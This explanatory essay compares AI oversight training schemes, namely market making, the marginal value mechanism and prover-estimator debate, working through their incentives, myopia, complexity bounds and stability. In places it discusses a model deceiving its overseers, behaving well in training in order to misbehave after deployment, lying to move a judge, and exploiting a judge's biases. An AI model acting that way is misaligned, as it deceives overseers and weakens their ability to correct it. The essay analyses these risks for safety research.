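The market maker's second prediction was its worst, because it shifted in response to an argument that the adversary was about to undercut. Training pushes the market maker to anticipate the reply. Once it had learned to, it would predict 70% both before and after the first argument, and the adversary would get no reward for leaving out the reply. The deployed model should then be able to state what the judge would believe after hearing everything relevant, without anyone having to produce the arguments.

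Hubinger explains the name by imagining a trader who can influence the event that a market is betting on. Suppose a share that pays $1 for "yes" costs 60 cents, and the trader has an argument that will raise the probability to 85%. The trader can buy the share before making the argument and expect a return of 42%. Once the price is 85 cents, a "no" share costs 15 cents. An argument that lowers the probability to 70% would raise its value to 30 cents, a return of 100%. If the developer measured the adversary's reward as a trader's return, the correction in the example would earn more than the exaggeration, although it moved the price less. If the price stays the same while such traders are active, this suggests that nobody has an argument left that would change it.

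### Why the models must look only one step ahead

Hubinger's adversary can gain from patience in the same way as Grace's liar. Suppose the market maker is early in training and simply updates on each of the eight pieces of evidence from Grace's case as it is shown. If the adversary maximizes only its present move, it first shows all five supporting pieces, which raise the prediction from 40% to 96%. It then shows the three opposing pieces, which lower the prediction to 73%. Its moves add up to 0.78. If it alternates between supporting and opposing pieces, it keeps the prediction near the middle of the scale, where each piece has a larger effect, and its moves add up to 1.36.

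The judge reaches 73% either way if the run continues to the end. But if the developer stops it after two rounds, the judge who faced the patient adversary has seen one piece on each side and is still at 40%, so the developer trains the market maker to predict a poorly informed judge.

Hubinger therefore requires both models to be myopic, meaning that each optimizes only its reward for the present step. A myopic adversary has no incentive to save evidence for later. The market maker must be myopic because a predictor that plans ahead might choose its predictions to influence the judge.

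Hubinger sees this requirement as an advantage over debate. A debater has to plan several moves ahead within a debate, but it must not sacrifice one debate to gain in later ones, or behave well in training so that it can misbehave after deployment. An inspector would have to work out how far ahead the debater is planning. In market making, neither model should plan beyond the present step, and Hubinger expects that to be easier to check.

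Scoring each step separately avoids rewarding a model for planning ahead, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will be myopic. Hubinger would therefore have a person inspect both models, with help from the market maker, and add a penalty to the loss of any model that showed signs of planning beyond the present step. To be useful for this, the market maker would need practice on questions about oversight. The weak point is that the market maker, which is the model the developer means to deploy, would be helping to inspect itself.

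Hubinger didn't claim to have solved this. A commenter asked what would happen if people asked the trained model a consequential question that would take them far longer to settle than anything in its training. Hubinger guessed that simply scaling up current methods would produce a deceptive model that tried to trick them. Hubinger argued that market making is a good target for training, and that its compatibility with myopia might make the target easier to hit.

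### Cross-examining the adversary

The adversary may be able to move the prediction further with lies than with true statements. Hubinger borrows his answer from a version of debate in which each debater can question earlier copies of its opponent. In market making, the developer would save a copy of the adversary with each argument it wrote. In later rounds, the adversary could question that copy, look for contradictions, or use interpretability tools to examine the copy's internal computation as it wrote the argument.

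Suppose the study that raised the prediction from 60% to 85% was invented. In the next round, the adversary questions the saved copy and shows that the copy knew this, and the prediction falls back to 60%. The adversary earns 0.25 for exposing the lie, the same amount the lie earned.

The adversary was still rewarded for the lie when it told it, though, and a myopic adversary doesn't take exposure in the next round into account. Training discourages lying by teaching the market maker that exposed lies don't affect the judge's final belief. The market maker then stops reacting to such arguments, and the adversary gets no reward for them. Cross-examination therefore works only against lies that the adversary can expose often enough for the market maker to learn the pattern.

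The exposure also has to reach the judge. One commenter on Hubinger's post described an opening argument that persuades the judge and makes them ignore everything that follows. The market maker would correctly predict that no later argument would matter, so its prediction would settle immediately. The commenter added that debate seems to have the same problem.

### Questions with open answers

A model that can only give probabilities for yes-or-no questions is of limited use, so Hubinger extends the scheme to questions that the judge answers in words. The market maker assigns a probability to every answer the judge might write, as language models already do when they produce text. The adversary looks for arguments that change this distribution as much as possible, and the developer scores the market maker by how well it predicted the judge's actual answer. Under the logarithmic score, for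 example, a market maker that gave the judge's eventual answer a 30% chance would have a loss of −ln 0.3, or about 1.20.

An argument that leads the judge to write "about a thousand" instead of "roughly 1,000" changes the distribution over texts but not the answer. Unless the developer measures change in a way that ignores wording, the adversary could earn rewards for influencing the judge's style.

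Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different generalisation, for judges who have to choose an action. Copies of a model take turns offering information, and after each contribution the judge notes which action now looks best. When no copy has more to add, the judge uses everything they have learned to estimate how good each of those choices was. Each copy's reward is the estimated improvement in the judge's choice from just before its contribution to just after it, minus the cost of producing the information.

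This works like Hanson's market scoring rule, with the judge's final opinion in place of an observed outcome. It removes the reward for moving the judge in the wrong direction. If the action is to state a probability and the judge uses the Brier loss, the scores for the arguments that moved the forecast from 60% to 85% and then back to a final 70% are easy to compute. The first scores −0.0125 and the second scores +0.0225. In the earlier example of the claim and its correction, a copy that offers only the claim loses 0.047 nats once another copy supplies the correction.

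Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh would allow as many copies as necessary to take part. A fixed number of copies could collude to raise their total reward, but the possibility that another copy will join and expose them should prevent this. In their analysis, if the copies have perfect foresight, the first offers the information that the judge will value most among the contributions that no later copy could profitably challenge, and the others stay silent.

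They also show how this can leave the judge with the wrong answer. Suppose the judge prefers option A, but option B is better by one unit. The model knows a fact that favours B, a second fact that costs little to produce and seems to refute the first, and a third fact that shows the refutation is mistaken but costs 100 units to produce. No copy will spend 100 units to defend a gain of one, so the first copy never mentions the fact that favours B, and the judge chooses A. Experts are in much the same position when they are right but would need far too long to prove it to a layperson. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope someone can prove a limit on how much the judge loses in such cases, based on the cost of defending the right answer.

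### How market making differs from debate

*Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, treats market making as a variant of debate. Unlike a debater, though, the adversary in market making has no side to defend and may argue for an answer in one round and against it in the next. The developer also deploys a model that has learned to predict the judge's final belief and never has to defend anything, whereas a trained debater has learned to give answers it can defend.

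Hubinger nevertheless expects the two methods to give very similar answers if training goes well. A yes-or-no question has only two positions to argue for, and both methods are meant to reach what the judge would think after hearing the best case for each. On an open question, a debate between two models covers only the two most convincing answers. The market maker's prediction has to account for anything the adversary might say in favour of any answer, so Hubinger thinks it should be closer to what the judge would believe after full reflection. Both methods can still go wrong if the judge finds some false argument more convincing than any true one.

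Researchers have so far tried market making with language models only on a small scale. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024), Holmes had openly available models play the roles without training them. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes a simplified version that runs complete cycles.

The main argument for preferring debate to market making is that the judge's task is easier. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that a judge in a debate only has to recognise which of two arguments is better, whereas a judge in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments. If the judge can't do that, a market maker that has learned to predict the judge accurately will give the wrong answer.

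## What predicting the judge can and cannot reach

For unargued knowledge, the most important limit of these schemes is the judge's ignorance, as the drug example shows. Suppose that no argument the AI or an adversary can make moves the judge from 50%, although the AI puts the chance at 20%. The table compares the expected logarithmic loss of two reports, assuming that the 20% is right. This loss is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

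| Report | Loss against the judge's final 50% | Loss against the trial result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.693 | 0.2 × 0.693 + 0.8 × 0.693 = 0.693 |
| 20% | 0.5 × 1.609 + 0.5 × 0.223 = 0.916 | 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.8 × 0.223 = 0.500 |

If the developer scores the AI against the judge, saying 20% instead of 50% raises its expected loss by 0.22 nats. If the developer scores it against the trial, saying 20% lowers its expected loss by 0.19 nats. Another proper scoring rule would not help, because all of them reward honest predictions of whatever the developer scores against, which here is the judge's opinion. Under squared loss, for example, the judge-based penalty is 0.09 for saying 20% and zero for saying 50%.

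Judge-based scoring rewards some hunches. Suppose the AI has learned that early studies of a certain kind usually turn out to be flawed, but can't say what is wrong with this one. If it expects the adversary to find the flaw and the judge's final probability to be 20%, it does best by predicting 20%. The AI doesn't need to be able to make the argument itself, as long as someone makes it before the judge decides.

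### A judge who trusts the record

The judge could instead look at how the AI's earlier forecasts turned out. If they were reliable, the judge has good reason to believe the AI when it next forecasts 20%, even without an explanation. A judge who accepts this moves to 20%, and the AI no longer loses anything by giving that forecast.

But someone has to build that record by comparing forecasts with trial results, so the evidence still comes from observed outcomes. The AI also made those forecasts when it had a reason to be accurate. If the developer now scores it against a judge who adopts whatever probability it reports, every report will match the judge's belief. Under the squared loss, reports of 20%, 50% and 90% all earn a perfect score. Under the logarithmic loss, reporting 20% gives a loss of 0.500 and reporting 1% gives a loss of only 0.056, because a nearly certain judge is easier to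 predict. A model that learned this would move its reports towards 0% or 100%.

Partial trust has a different problem. Suppose the judge gives 90% of the weight to the AI's report and 10% to their own starting belief of 50%. If the AI reports 20%, the judge ends at 23%. The developer then trains the AI towards 23%, and the next time the judge ends at 25.7%. This continues until the AI reports 50%, the only report that matches the judge's final belief.

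*AI safety via market making* requires myopia, which would stop the market maker from manipulating a trusting judge but would not prevent the drift to 50%. That drift happens even if the AI treats the judge's belief as fixed at every step.

The record is more useful if the trusted forecast comes from a different model. A developer could train a forecaster on trial results, stop training it, and let the adversary quote its 20% forecast to the judge. The market maker would then do best by predicting 20%. Judge-based scoring would pass on knowledge that nobody can argue for, but only on questions similar enough to those in the forecaster's record that the judge trusts the forecaster.

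### Short proofs and long ones

Even when arguments exist, predicting the judge may reach fewer of them than debate does. The commenter who thought judges have an easier job in debate made this point by comparing debate to the complexity class PSPACE and market making to the class NP. Complexity classes group problems by the resources needed to solve them, and NP contains the problems in which a correct "yes" has a proof short enough to check quickly. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

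The commenter's example is adding up N numbers when each argument can mention only two numbers and their sum. In a debate over 1,024 numbers, Alice and Bob can halve the list repeatedly, as they did with the primes, and after ten splits they reach a single number that the judge can look up. The judge never checks the other halves, but can accept them because Bob had the chance to object.

In market making, the judge has no such reason to trust the adversary's figure for half the list, so the arguments have to cover all 1,023 additions. If both methods use short transcripts, market making can answer fewer questions. Using longer transcripts to make up for this requires more compute for training.

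In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have since studied how much a judge has to read. They define a debate's query complexity as the number of bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. They describe the problems that debate can decide efficiently as PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a short hint that can depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself.

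### Letting arguments cite other predictions

Hubinger replied that market making could add up the list with a single argument if the adversary were allowed to cite the market maker's predictions on other questions. Suppose the numbers are 3, 9, 4 and 6. The adversary can say the total is 22 because the market maker predicts 12 for the first half and 10 for the second. The judge only has to check that 12 + 10 = 22.

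The judge follows a strict rule and ignores every other kind of argument. Hubinger then proves by induction that the market maker must be right, provided that training has left it with no prediction that an acceptable argument could change:

1. For a list of one number, the judge accepts only an argument that points to the number. A wrong prediction would let the adversary change it, so the prediction must be right.
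2. For a longer list, the judge accepts only a total that equals the sum of the market maker's predictions for the two halves.
3. If the predictions for all shorter lists are right, the only total the judge will accept is the right one, so the prediction for the longer list must also be right.

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger extends this to any problem that a computer program can settle in finite time. The program runs on a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. The adversary shows the judge one step of the computation and cites the market maker's prediction of the final result from that step. The judge can check the last step directly, so the prediction from that step must be correct, then the prediction from the step before it, and so on back to the start.

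This version needs pointers, which are links to texts that may be too long for the judge to read in full. For the case without pointers, Hubinger breaks the computation into small questions, such as which symbol is at a given position after a given number of steps. Even if the computation takes 2^100 steps, the judge can write the number of any step in about 100 binary digits.

The post compares several methods by the largest class of problems that Hubinger could show they reach, assuming that training produces an optimal model:

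| Method | Class | Problems in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the judge | P | A computer can solve them quickly |
| Debate | PSPACE | A computer can solve them with modest memory |
| Market making | EXP | A computer can solve them in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | A correct "yes" has a proof that takes at most exponential time to check |
| Market making with pointers | R | A computer can solve them in some finite time |

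The table gives lower bounds, so a method may reach further. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger extended the EXP result to several other methods, including one that trains a model to imitate a person who can consult that model. Much of the additional reach therefore seems to come from letting the judge consult the model, which doesn't require an adversary.

We can conclude little from these results about models that developers can train. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued that no physical machine could follow the optimal strategies in these proofs, so safety arguments that assume such strategies don't cover real models. Hubinger broadly agreed and said that developers would need guarantees that hold for non-optimal strategies. Another commenter pointed out that people can solve small cases of problems thought to be outside P, but can't multiply a trillion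 numbers together, which is a problem in P. The proofs also concern knowledge that breaks down into steps a judge can check. The drug forecast doesn't break down this way, so none of these complexity classes covers it.

### Circular support

The first commenter's main objection to Hubinger's reply was that the judge would be trusting predictions without being able to check them. Early in training, many of these predictions will be wrong. If the adversary cites a wrong one and the judge accepts it, the developer trains the market maker on a wrong answer.

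In the example with the list of numbers, the errors eventually disappear because every claim rests on claims about shorter lists. Other questions may not have such an order. The commenter imagines a market maker that treats both 2 + 5 = 8 and 8 − 5 = 2 as true. The adversary can defend each claim by citing the other, and the judge will find no fault in the algebra connecting them. The error is obvious with numbers this small, but the equations could be too long for the judge to check.

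The reasoning is even more directly circular if a judge adopts the market maker's number because of its good record. The judge then answers 90% because the market maker predicted it, and that prediction is correct only because the judge adopts it.

Another participant thought that the judge would usually prefer the argument that builds on simpler cases. If the market maker predicts that all but the last number on a list add up to 143, and the last number is 12, adding 12 to 143 is more straightforward than starting from the total of a longer list and subtracting. A judge who knows that a partly trained model is more reliable on short lists has another reason to prefer the argument from the shorter list, so correct answers should spread from short lists to long ones. The participant admitted that this was less natural outside mathematics, where it may not be obvious which of two questions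 is simpler.

Hubinger thought the judge could, in theory, always arrange the claims so that none supported itself. The commenter replied that a real judge could not, but conceded that the problem might not matter in practice. There are usually many ways to argue for the truth, and a false belief persists only if all of them fail in the same way.

Debate has an additional protection, because the transcript shows a whole chain of claims and an opponent can point out any circular reasoning that fits inside it. In another proposal in the discussion, debaters must give up some of their score to examine a claim further, and the judge trusts no disputed claim until someone has supported it. An honest debater gives up score until the argument reaches a claim the judge can check, while a debater with a circular argument will never reach one, however much score they give up.

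A reader also objected that debate could reach R too if its models always answered smaller questions correctly. Hubinger replied that the proof derives this one question size at a time rather than assuming it, and that the same approach fails for debate because debate works only for trees of arguments short enough for the judge to assess. The reader also worried that errors could build up. If each of the 1,023 additions behind a total has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is about 36%. Hubinger's guarantee applies only in the limit of unlimited training data.

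### The coins that never settle

The same commenter doubted that market making would settle on the truth even when the truth was easy to find. In the commenter's example, the judge must estimate how many of a large number of flipped coins came up heads. Both models can see all the coins, but the judge can look at only one at a time. The judge counts the heads seen so far and assumes that half of the remaining coins are heads, which is reasonable if the adversary chooses coins at random.

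Suppose there are 1,000 coins, of which 530 are heads, and the run lasts ten rounds. The judge starts with an estimate of 500 heads. If the adversary reveals a random coin in each round, the judge's final estimate must be between 495 and 505. The market maker can see that the answer is 530, but its best first prediction is 500.3, the judge's average final estimate. Each new coin moves that prediction by about half a head, so the adversary earns a reward every round.

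If the market maker reported 530 from the start and no argument could change that report, the adversary would earn nothing. The commenter thought that when there are enough rounds to reveal every coin, the adversary might avoid this by sometimes revealing a coin and sometimes revealing nothing, so that the market maker could never predict with certainty what the judge would see.

Hubinger objected that a myopic adversary would not do this. The commenter replied that it would, because the randomness earns a reward at every step. They were using different definitions of myopia. Hubinger's myopic adversary chooses the argument that will move the current market maker furthest, without considering how its own habits affected what the market maker learned. Training such an adversary would require additional constraints, and Hubinger conceded that nobody knew whether they would work.

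The commenter was more confident about debate, which is a zero-sum game, and thought one could prove that two debaters trained against each other would converge. In market making, an adversary's argument changes the situation the adversary will face in the next round, but its training is meant to leave out this effect, so it is hard even to define the problem the adversary is solving.

A better judge could avoid the problem with coins. Counting heads is the same as adding up ones and zeros, so the judge could ignore samples and follow Hubinger's rule for lists. But the commenter saw no reason to expect people to find such a rule for every question. An adversary could also use samples to mislead the judge. It could say that it picked two of 100 numbers at random, got 20 and 30, and estimates the total at 2,500, when it actually chose two of the largest and the total is about 1,000. Hubinger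 expected a later argument to expose this, but that argument has to fit into the transcript.

Some questions need far more discussion than fits in any transcript. One commenter's example was asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea. After a fixed number of rounds, the market maker's prediction would mostly reflect what that person already believed, but Hubinger intended each run to continue until the prediction stopped changing.

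### Scoring information by the decisions it improves

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a scheme for decisions of any kind that starts from the problem of withheld context. In their example, a claim raises the probability of an event from 10% to 40%, and a correction then lowers it to 20%. When the claim is true, the correction also applies in one case out of three. The event has a 20% chance if the correction applies and a 50% chance if it doesn't, so a buyer who hears only the claim takes the weighted average, which is 40%.

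A shrewd buyer might infer from the seller's silence that the correction applies, because if it didn't, the seller could say so, raise the probability to 50% and earn more. But the buyer has to know that such a correction might exist, and a layperson facing an expert often won't.

When the information already exists and only has to be found, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh would let the buyer's AI agent buy information about an offer before paying for it, then information about that information, and so on to a fixed depth. The agent must also remember what it learns. In another of their examples, one seller warns that raw legumes are toxic, another warns that rice is unhealthy, and a comment on the first warning says that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent uses the comment only to judge the warning and then forgets it, the buyer eats rice, whereas an agent that remembers it can recommend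 boiled legumes, the best choice.

#### The marginal value mechanism

Training a model is different because new information costs something to produce. This is the case for which Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have copies of one model take turns, in what they call the marginal value mechanism. Let aₙ be the action that looks best to the judge after n contributions, U(a) the value of taking action a, and cₙ the cost of the nth contribution. Once the contributions stop, that copy's reward is

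E[U(aₙ) − U(aₙ₋₁) | everything the judge has heard] − cₙ.

In the drug example, the company must decide whether to run the trial, and at a probability of 50% it would. If a copy produces laboratory data that lowers the judge's final probability to 20%, the company cancels the trial and avoids an expected loss of $40 million. The copy's reward is $40 million minus the cost of the data. If the data lowers the probability only to 40%, the company still runs the trial and the copy earns nothing for the data.

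An AI that says "20%" without evidence leaves the judge at 50% and also earns nothing. The theory appears to allow the statement alone to move the judge to 20%, because it assumes that the judge and the copies share the same prior probabilities and that the judge already knows how an AI's statements relate to the truth. In practice, the judge would have to learn that relation from the AI's track record.

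#### What the copies say at equilibrium

With perfect foresight, only the first copy contributes, and its contribution must be what Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call inextensible. A new contribution extends the earlier ones if, once the judge has heard it, its expected benefit is at least its cost. The first contribution is inextensible if nobody can extend it, or if every extension has a reply after which no successful challenge remains.

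The claim that raises the probability to 40% can still be extended with a correction. The correction is worth 0.09 nats to the judge under the logarithmic score, so another copy will supply it if the penalty for making it is smaller than that and it has no rebuttal. The first copy therefore has to include the correction or say something else.

Debate relies on the same back-and-forth of challenge and reply. Each copy here optimizes only the reward for its own contribution, but it must still predict how several others would reply, whereas Hubinger wants models that do not look beyond the present step.

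The equilibrium can leave the judge with the wrong answer, as in the earlier example where option B is better by one unit but defending it reduces a copy's payoff by 100. The result depends on how much is at stake. If B were better by 1,000 units, a copy that defended it would gain 900, so no copy would expect to gain from the misleading refutation. The first copy could then safely offer the fact that favours B.

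The limit on the judge's loss that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope for would help with facts that take a lot of effort to explain. It would not help with the drug forecast, because the AI has no defence of its 20% to offer.

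## Scoring probability estimates inside a debate

A developer can also keep the debate but have only one debater argue. In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, only assigns probabilities to them. Bob never has to explain his probabilities or point out where Alice's argument goes wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the protocol to deal with obfuscated arguments, where Bob usually loses an ordinary debate because he has to pick the faulty step. In this protocol Alice picks the step, and she gains only if she can tell whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

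*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a version in which Bob can state the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones. In the original proof, these conditional probabilities were confused with marginal ones, which describe each subclaim taken alone. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, the tenth has a 90% chance of being true taken alone, but it is certainly false if the first nine are true. In the corrected version of July 2026, which adds Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun as authors, Bob states a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims (1,024 combinations when Alice offers ten).

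### A bet at Bob's price

Before the first round, Alice answers the main question and Bob states a probability that the claim is true. A random number generator that neither of them controls then draws "true" or "false" with that probability, and Alice receives a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
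2. She breaks the claim into subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob states a joint distribution over the answers to the subclaims.
4. The random number generator draws one set of answers from Bob's distribution, and a fixed rule works out whether the current claim is true if those answers are right.
5. Alice wins or loses her bet from the first step according to that result.
6. She picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. Bob's marginal probability for it becomes the price of the next bet.

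In the last round, the judge answers the remaining question directly, and that answer settles the bet. If the rounds count down from d to 0, Alice's reward in round k is

rᵏ × a × (m − p).

Here p is the probability Bob has already assigned to the current claim, and a is +1 if Alice called p too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. The result m is 1 if the claim came out true and 0 if false. The constant r is less than 1, so later rounds count for more. Bob receives the same amount with the opposite sign.

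Apart from the weight rᵏ, this is a bet at a price that Bob sets. If Bob says 90% and Alice calls that too low, she in effect buys a ticket from him for 90 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true. If she calls it too high, she sells him the ticket for 90 cents. The payment is linear in Bob's probability, so it is not a proper scoring rule, but Bob still has a reason to be accurate because Alice chooses her side after seeing his price. If the true chance is 70% and he quotes 90%, she sells and gains 20 cents on average. If he quotes 70%, she gains nothing on average from either side.

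Only the last round's bet depends on what the judge thinks. In every earlier round, the draw comes from Bob's own distribution, so Alice is betting that his new estimates contradict his old one.

### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by listing ten subclaims, all of which she says are true. She and her opponent, Bob, both know that the main claim is false and that exactly one subclaim is false, but neither knows which one. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0 and spreads his probability evenly over the ten combinations in which exactly one subclaim is false. Each subclaim then has a marginal probability of 0.9, while the conjunction of all ten has a probability of 0.

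Alice gains nothing on the main claim, because every draw from Bob's distribution contains a false subclaim and agrees with his price of 0. She then picks a subclaim at random, and suppose the judge can check it. If she calls 0.9 too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If she calls it too high, the signs reverse and the average is still zero. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have had to choose the subclaim and would have lost nine times in ten.

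Bob needs the joint distribution for this. If he treated the subclaims as independent and gave each a 90% chance, the probability that all ten are true would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which contradicts the 0 he gave the main claim. Lowering every estimate to 50% would bring that probability close to 0, but then each estimate would be badly wrong. The table shows Alice's average gain before weighting by round.

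| Bob's estimates for the subclaims | Implied chance that all ten are true | Gain on the main claim | Gain on a random subclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 each, exactly one false | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 each, independent | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.5 each, independent | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.4 |

The example depends on Alice being as ignorant as Bob. If she planted the flaw and remembers where it is, she can pick that subclaim, call 0.9 too high and gain 0.9 every time. Gurkenglas, a commenter on the 2025 post, asked about this case. Irving replied that in the theory, both debaters have the same heuristics, as if they were copies of one model, and that Bob should also be able to see Alice's context or thoughts. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, Irving would expect her to find arguments that Bob could not defend against.

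### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one result about honest provers and another about dishonest ones. They set r to 1/ρ, where ρ is the stability of Alice's argument, a number that is larger for more fragile arguments. V denotes Alice's total reward.

*Completeness.* Suppose Alice can answer the main question and every subquestion correctly, and her argument is stable. Then, on all but a small share of questions, she can guarantee herself an expected reward of

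E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1),

however much computing power Bob has.

*Soundness.* Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who holds her average reward over the questions to

E[V] ≤ P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The error η shrinks as Bob uses more computation. An Alice who always gives the wrong answer therefore earns almost nothing, even if her argument is obfuscated. Soundness does not require stability. If the only honest argument for a true claim is unstable, Alice may get no credit for it, but she still can't gain by defending false claims.

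Together the two results imply that Alice does best by answering correctly, provided she commits to a strategy first and Bob then plays his best response to it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend approximating it in training by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The developer can then check Alice's average reward. If it is well below 1/ρ^(d+1), she has not learned to give correct answers with stable arguments.

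The proof of soundness shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. It builds him by repeatedly looking for a bet that Alice could win and adjusting his probabilities until she has none left. Each adjustment requires the true answers, so nobody could run the procedure on a hard question. Bob's size is also a concern, because the bound on it grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. It grows this fast because he has to represent a full joint distribution. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

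### Stability

An honest Alice can face the same ten estimates of 0.9. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but Bob lies by giving the main claim a probability of 0 and again says that exactly one subclaim is false. His estimates agree with each other, so Alice gains nothing on the main claim. Although his estimate for the main claim is completely wrong, each subclaim estimate is off by only 0.1, so she gains only 0.1 by calling one of them too low.

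Stability limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's marginal probability is within ε of the truth, the chance of getting the main claim wrong is at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most published studies find a certain drug effective. Suppose two thirds of the studies do. To overturn the majority, Bob has to reject a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If he picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a one in four chance of being rejected, but the majority is always overturned. An error of 1/4 in each estimate therefore produces an error of 1 in the conclusion, so ρ is 4.

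For ten claims that must all be true, an error of 1/10 in each is enough, so ρ is 10. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) gives a more fragile case, in which 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion. One bad paper among the 50 overturns the majority, so ρ is 50.

A debate with one round of subclaims shows why r is 1/ρ. Take the drug studies, with ρ = 4 and r = 1/4, and suppose the claim is true but Bob gives it a probability of 0. This saves him the opening reward, which is r², or 1/16. Let e be his largest error on any study. By stability, his own distribution still makes the claim true with probability at least 1 − 4e, so Alice gains at least ¼(1 − 4e) on the first bet. She then picks the study with the largest error and gains e from the judge's answer. The total is at least

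¼(1 − 4e) + e = ¼,

whatever e is. Bob can lie all at once or spread the lie over the studies, but he pays at least 1/4 to save 1/16. In longer debates the same cancellation happens at every level.

### The size of the training signal

The expected rewards of an Alice who is always right and one who is always wrong differ by about 1/ρ^(d+1). This difference can be tiny compared with the largest possible gain on the final bet, which is 1.

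| Argument | ρ | Signal with d = 2 | Signal with d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds majority | 4 | 1/64 | 1/4,096 |
| Ten claims that must all be true | 10 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 |
| 50 papers out of 99 | 50 | 1/125,000 | about 1/16 billion |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, or about a thousand debates for a two-thirds majority at depth 5. By comparison, checking everything in a tree with 99 studies at each branch would take about 9.5 billion checks. But their estimate applies to a signal that is rare and easy to detect when it occurs. A bet at a price of 0.9 has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the developer would have to average about 1.5 million debates to reduce the typical error to 1/4,096.

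Bob's error η also has to be smaller than the signal, and the bound on his size grows with 1/η², which is about 17 million when η is 1/4,096. The equilibrium result guarantees that Alice is right 95% of the time in this case only if her decomposition is unstable for at most about two main questions in a million and contains a question she can't answer for at most about two in a million.

Alice can sometimes make an argument more stable by supplying several pieces of evidence for each claim and letting the majority decide. If three pieces are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three rely on the same faulty dataset, the majority may still be wrong 10% of the time. The protocol does not check independence, so a developer using this technique needs some other reason to believe the errors are independent. Independence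 matters here for safety as well as usefulness. Brown-Cohen and Irving are unsure whether a human judge could tell if three pieces of evidence were independent.

### How much unargued knowledge gets through

Bob can use patterns he has learned from data to estimate probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the protocol to code review, where finding a bug is hard but a reviewer can often tell from the code's structure where bugs are likely. Bob can likewise give a function a low probability of being correct without naming a bug, and Alice then has to supply tests showing that the code probably works. Developers could get Bob's estimates by sampling a model's answer several times or by reading the probability it assigns to the word "true".

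Alice has no such freedom. She has to break her claim into subclaims, and a single model has to correctly answer every question in the resulting tree, down to the ones the judge can check. This condition rules out a mathematical trick that Irving points out, in which one re-encodes a problem so that there is always plenty of independent evidence for the answer. Alice would have no way of answering the new questions.

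The drug forecast fails in either role. If the AI with the 20% estimate plays Alice, it has no subclaims to offer. If it plays Bob, it can say 20% without giving a reason, but the theorems cover only questions whose answer has a proof that people could check piece by piece, and nobody can write such a proof about a trial that has not happened. If the developer runs the debate anyway and it ends with a judge who says yes half the time, Alice calls 20% too low and gains 0.3 on average, and Bob learns to say 50%, as the market maker did. The protocol can therefore use a hunch about which part of an argument is weak, as long as the argument ends in something the judge can settle.

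The judge's answers also have to be right. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, imagined people who rate pleasant claims as probable and unpleasant ones as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can word them to exploit this bias. If Bob predicts the judge's biased answers, his estimates contradict one another and he loses the earlier bets. If he doesn't, he loses the last bet. Irving called this a big issue and gave the example that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

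### Whether the result changes much

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In a comment on the 2025 post, she called the title *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* "a bit misleading" and expected it to change in the next version, but the July 2026 version has the same title.

Barnes's main point was that the protocol doesn't solve the examples that she and Christiano had started from. A judge could always be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but that would exclude honest arguments too, as does the stability condition. In the dispute over RSA-2048, the honest debater relies on a proof, which fails if any step is wrong. Barnes read the 2025 definition of stability as excluding such arguments. The 2026 definition admits them, but if the proof has 1,024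 steps and Alice keeps dividing it in half, ρ is 2 and the depth is 10, so ρᵈ is 1,024 and the debate saves no work over checking every step.

Barnes would prefer a protocol that could show whether the debaters would know which branch contained the flaw if there were one. For example, mathematicians can often judge a proposed lemma quickly because they have the right concepts, but nobody can quickly judge which range of integers contains a factor of RSA-2048. Even that protocol would miss anything a model has learned but can't support with an argument humans understand. Her example, which she credits to Christiano, is unsupervised translation, where a model learns to translate a language without seeing translated examples.

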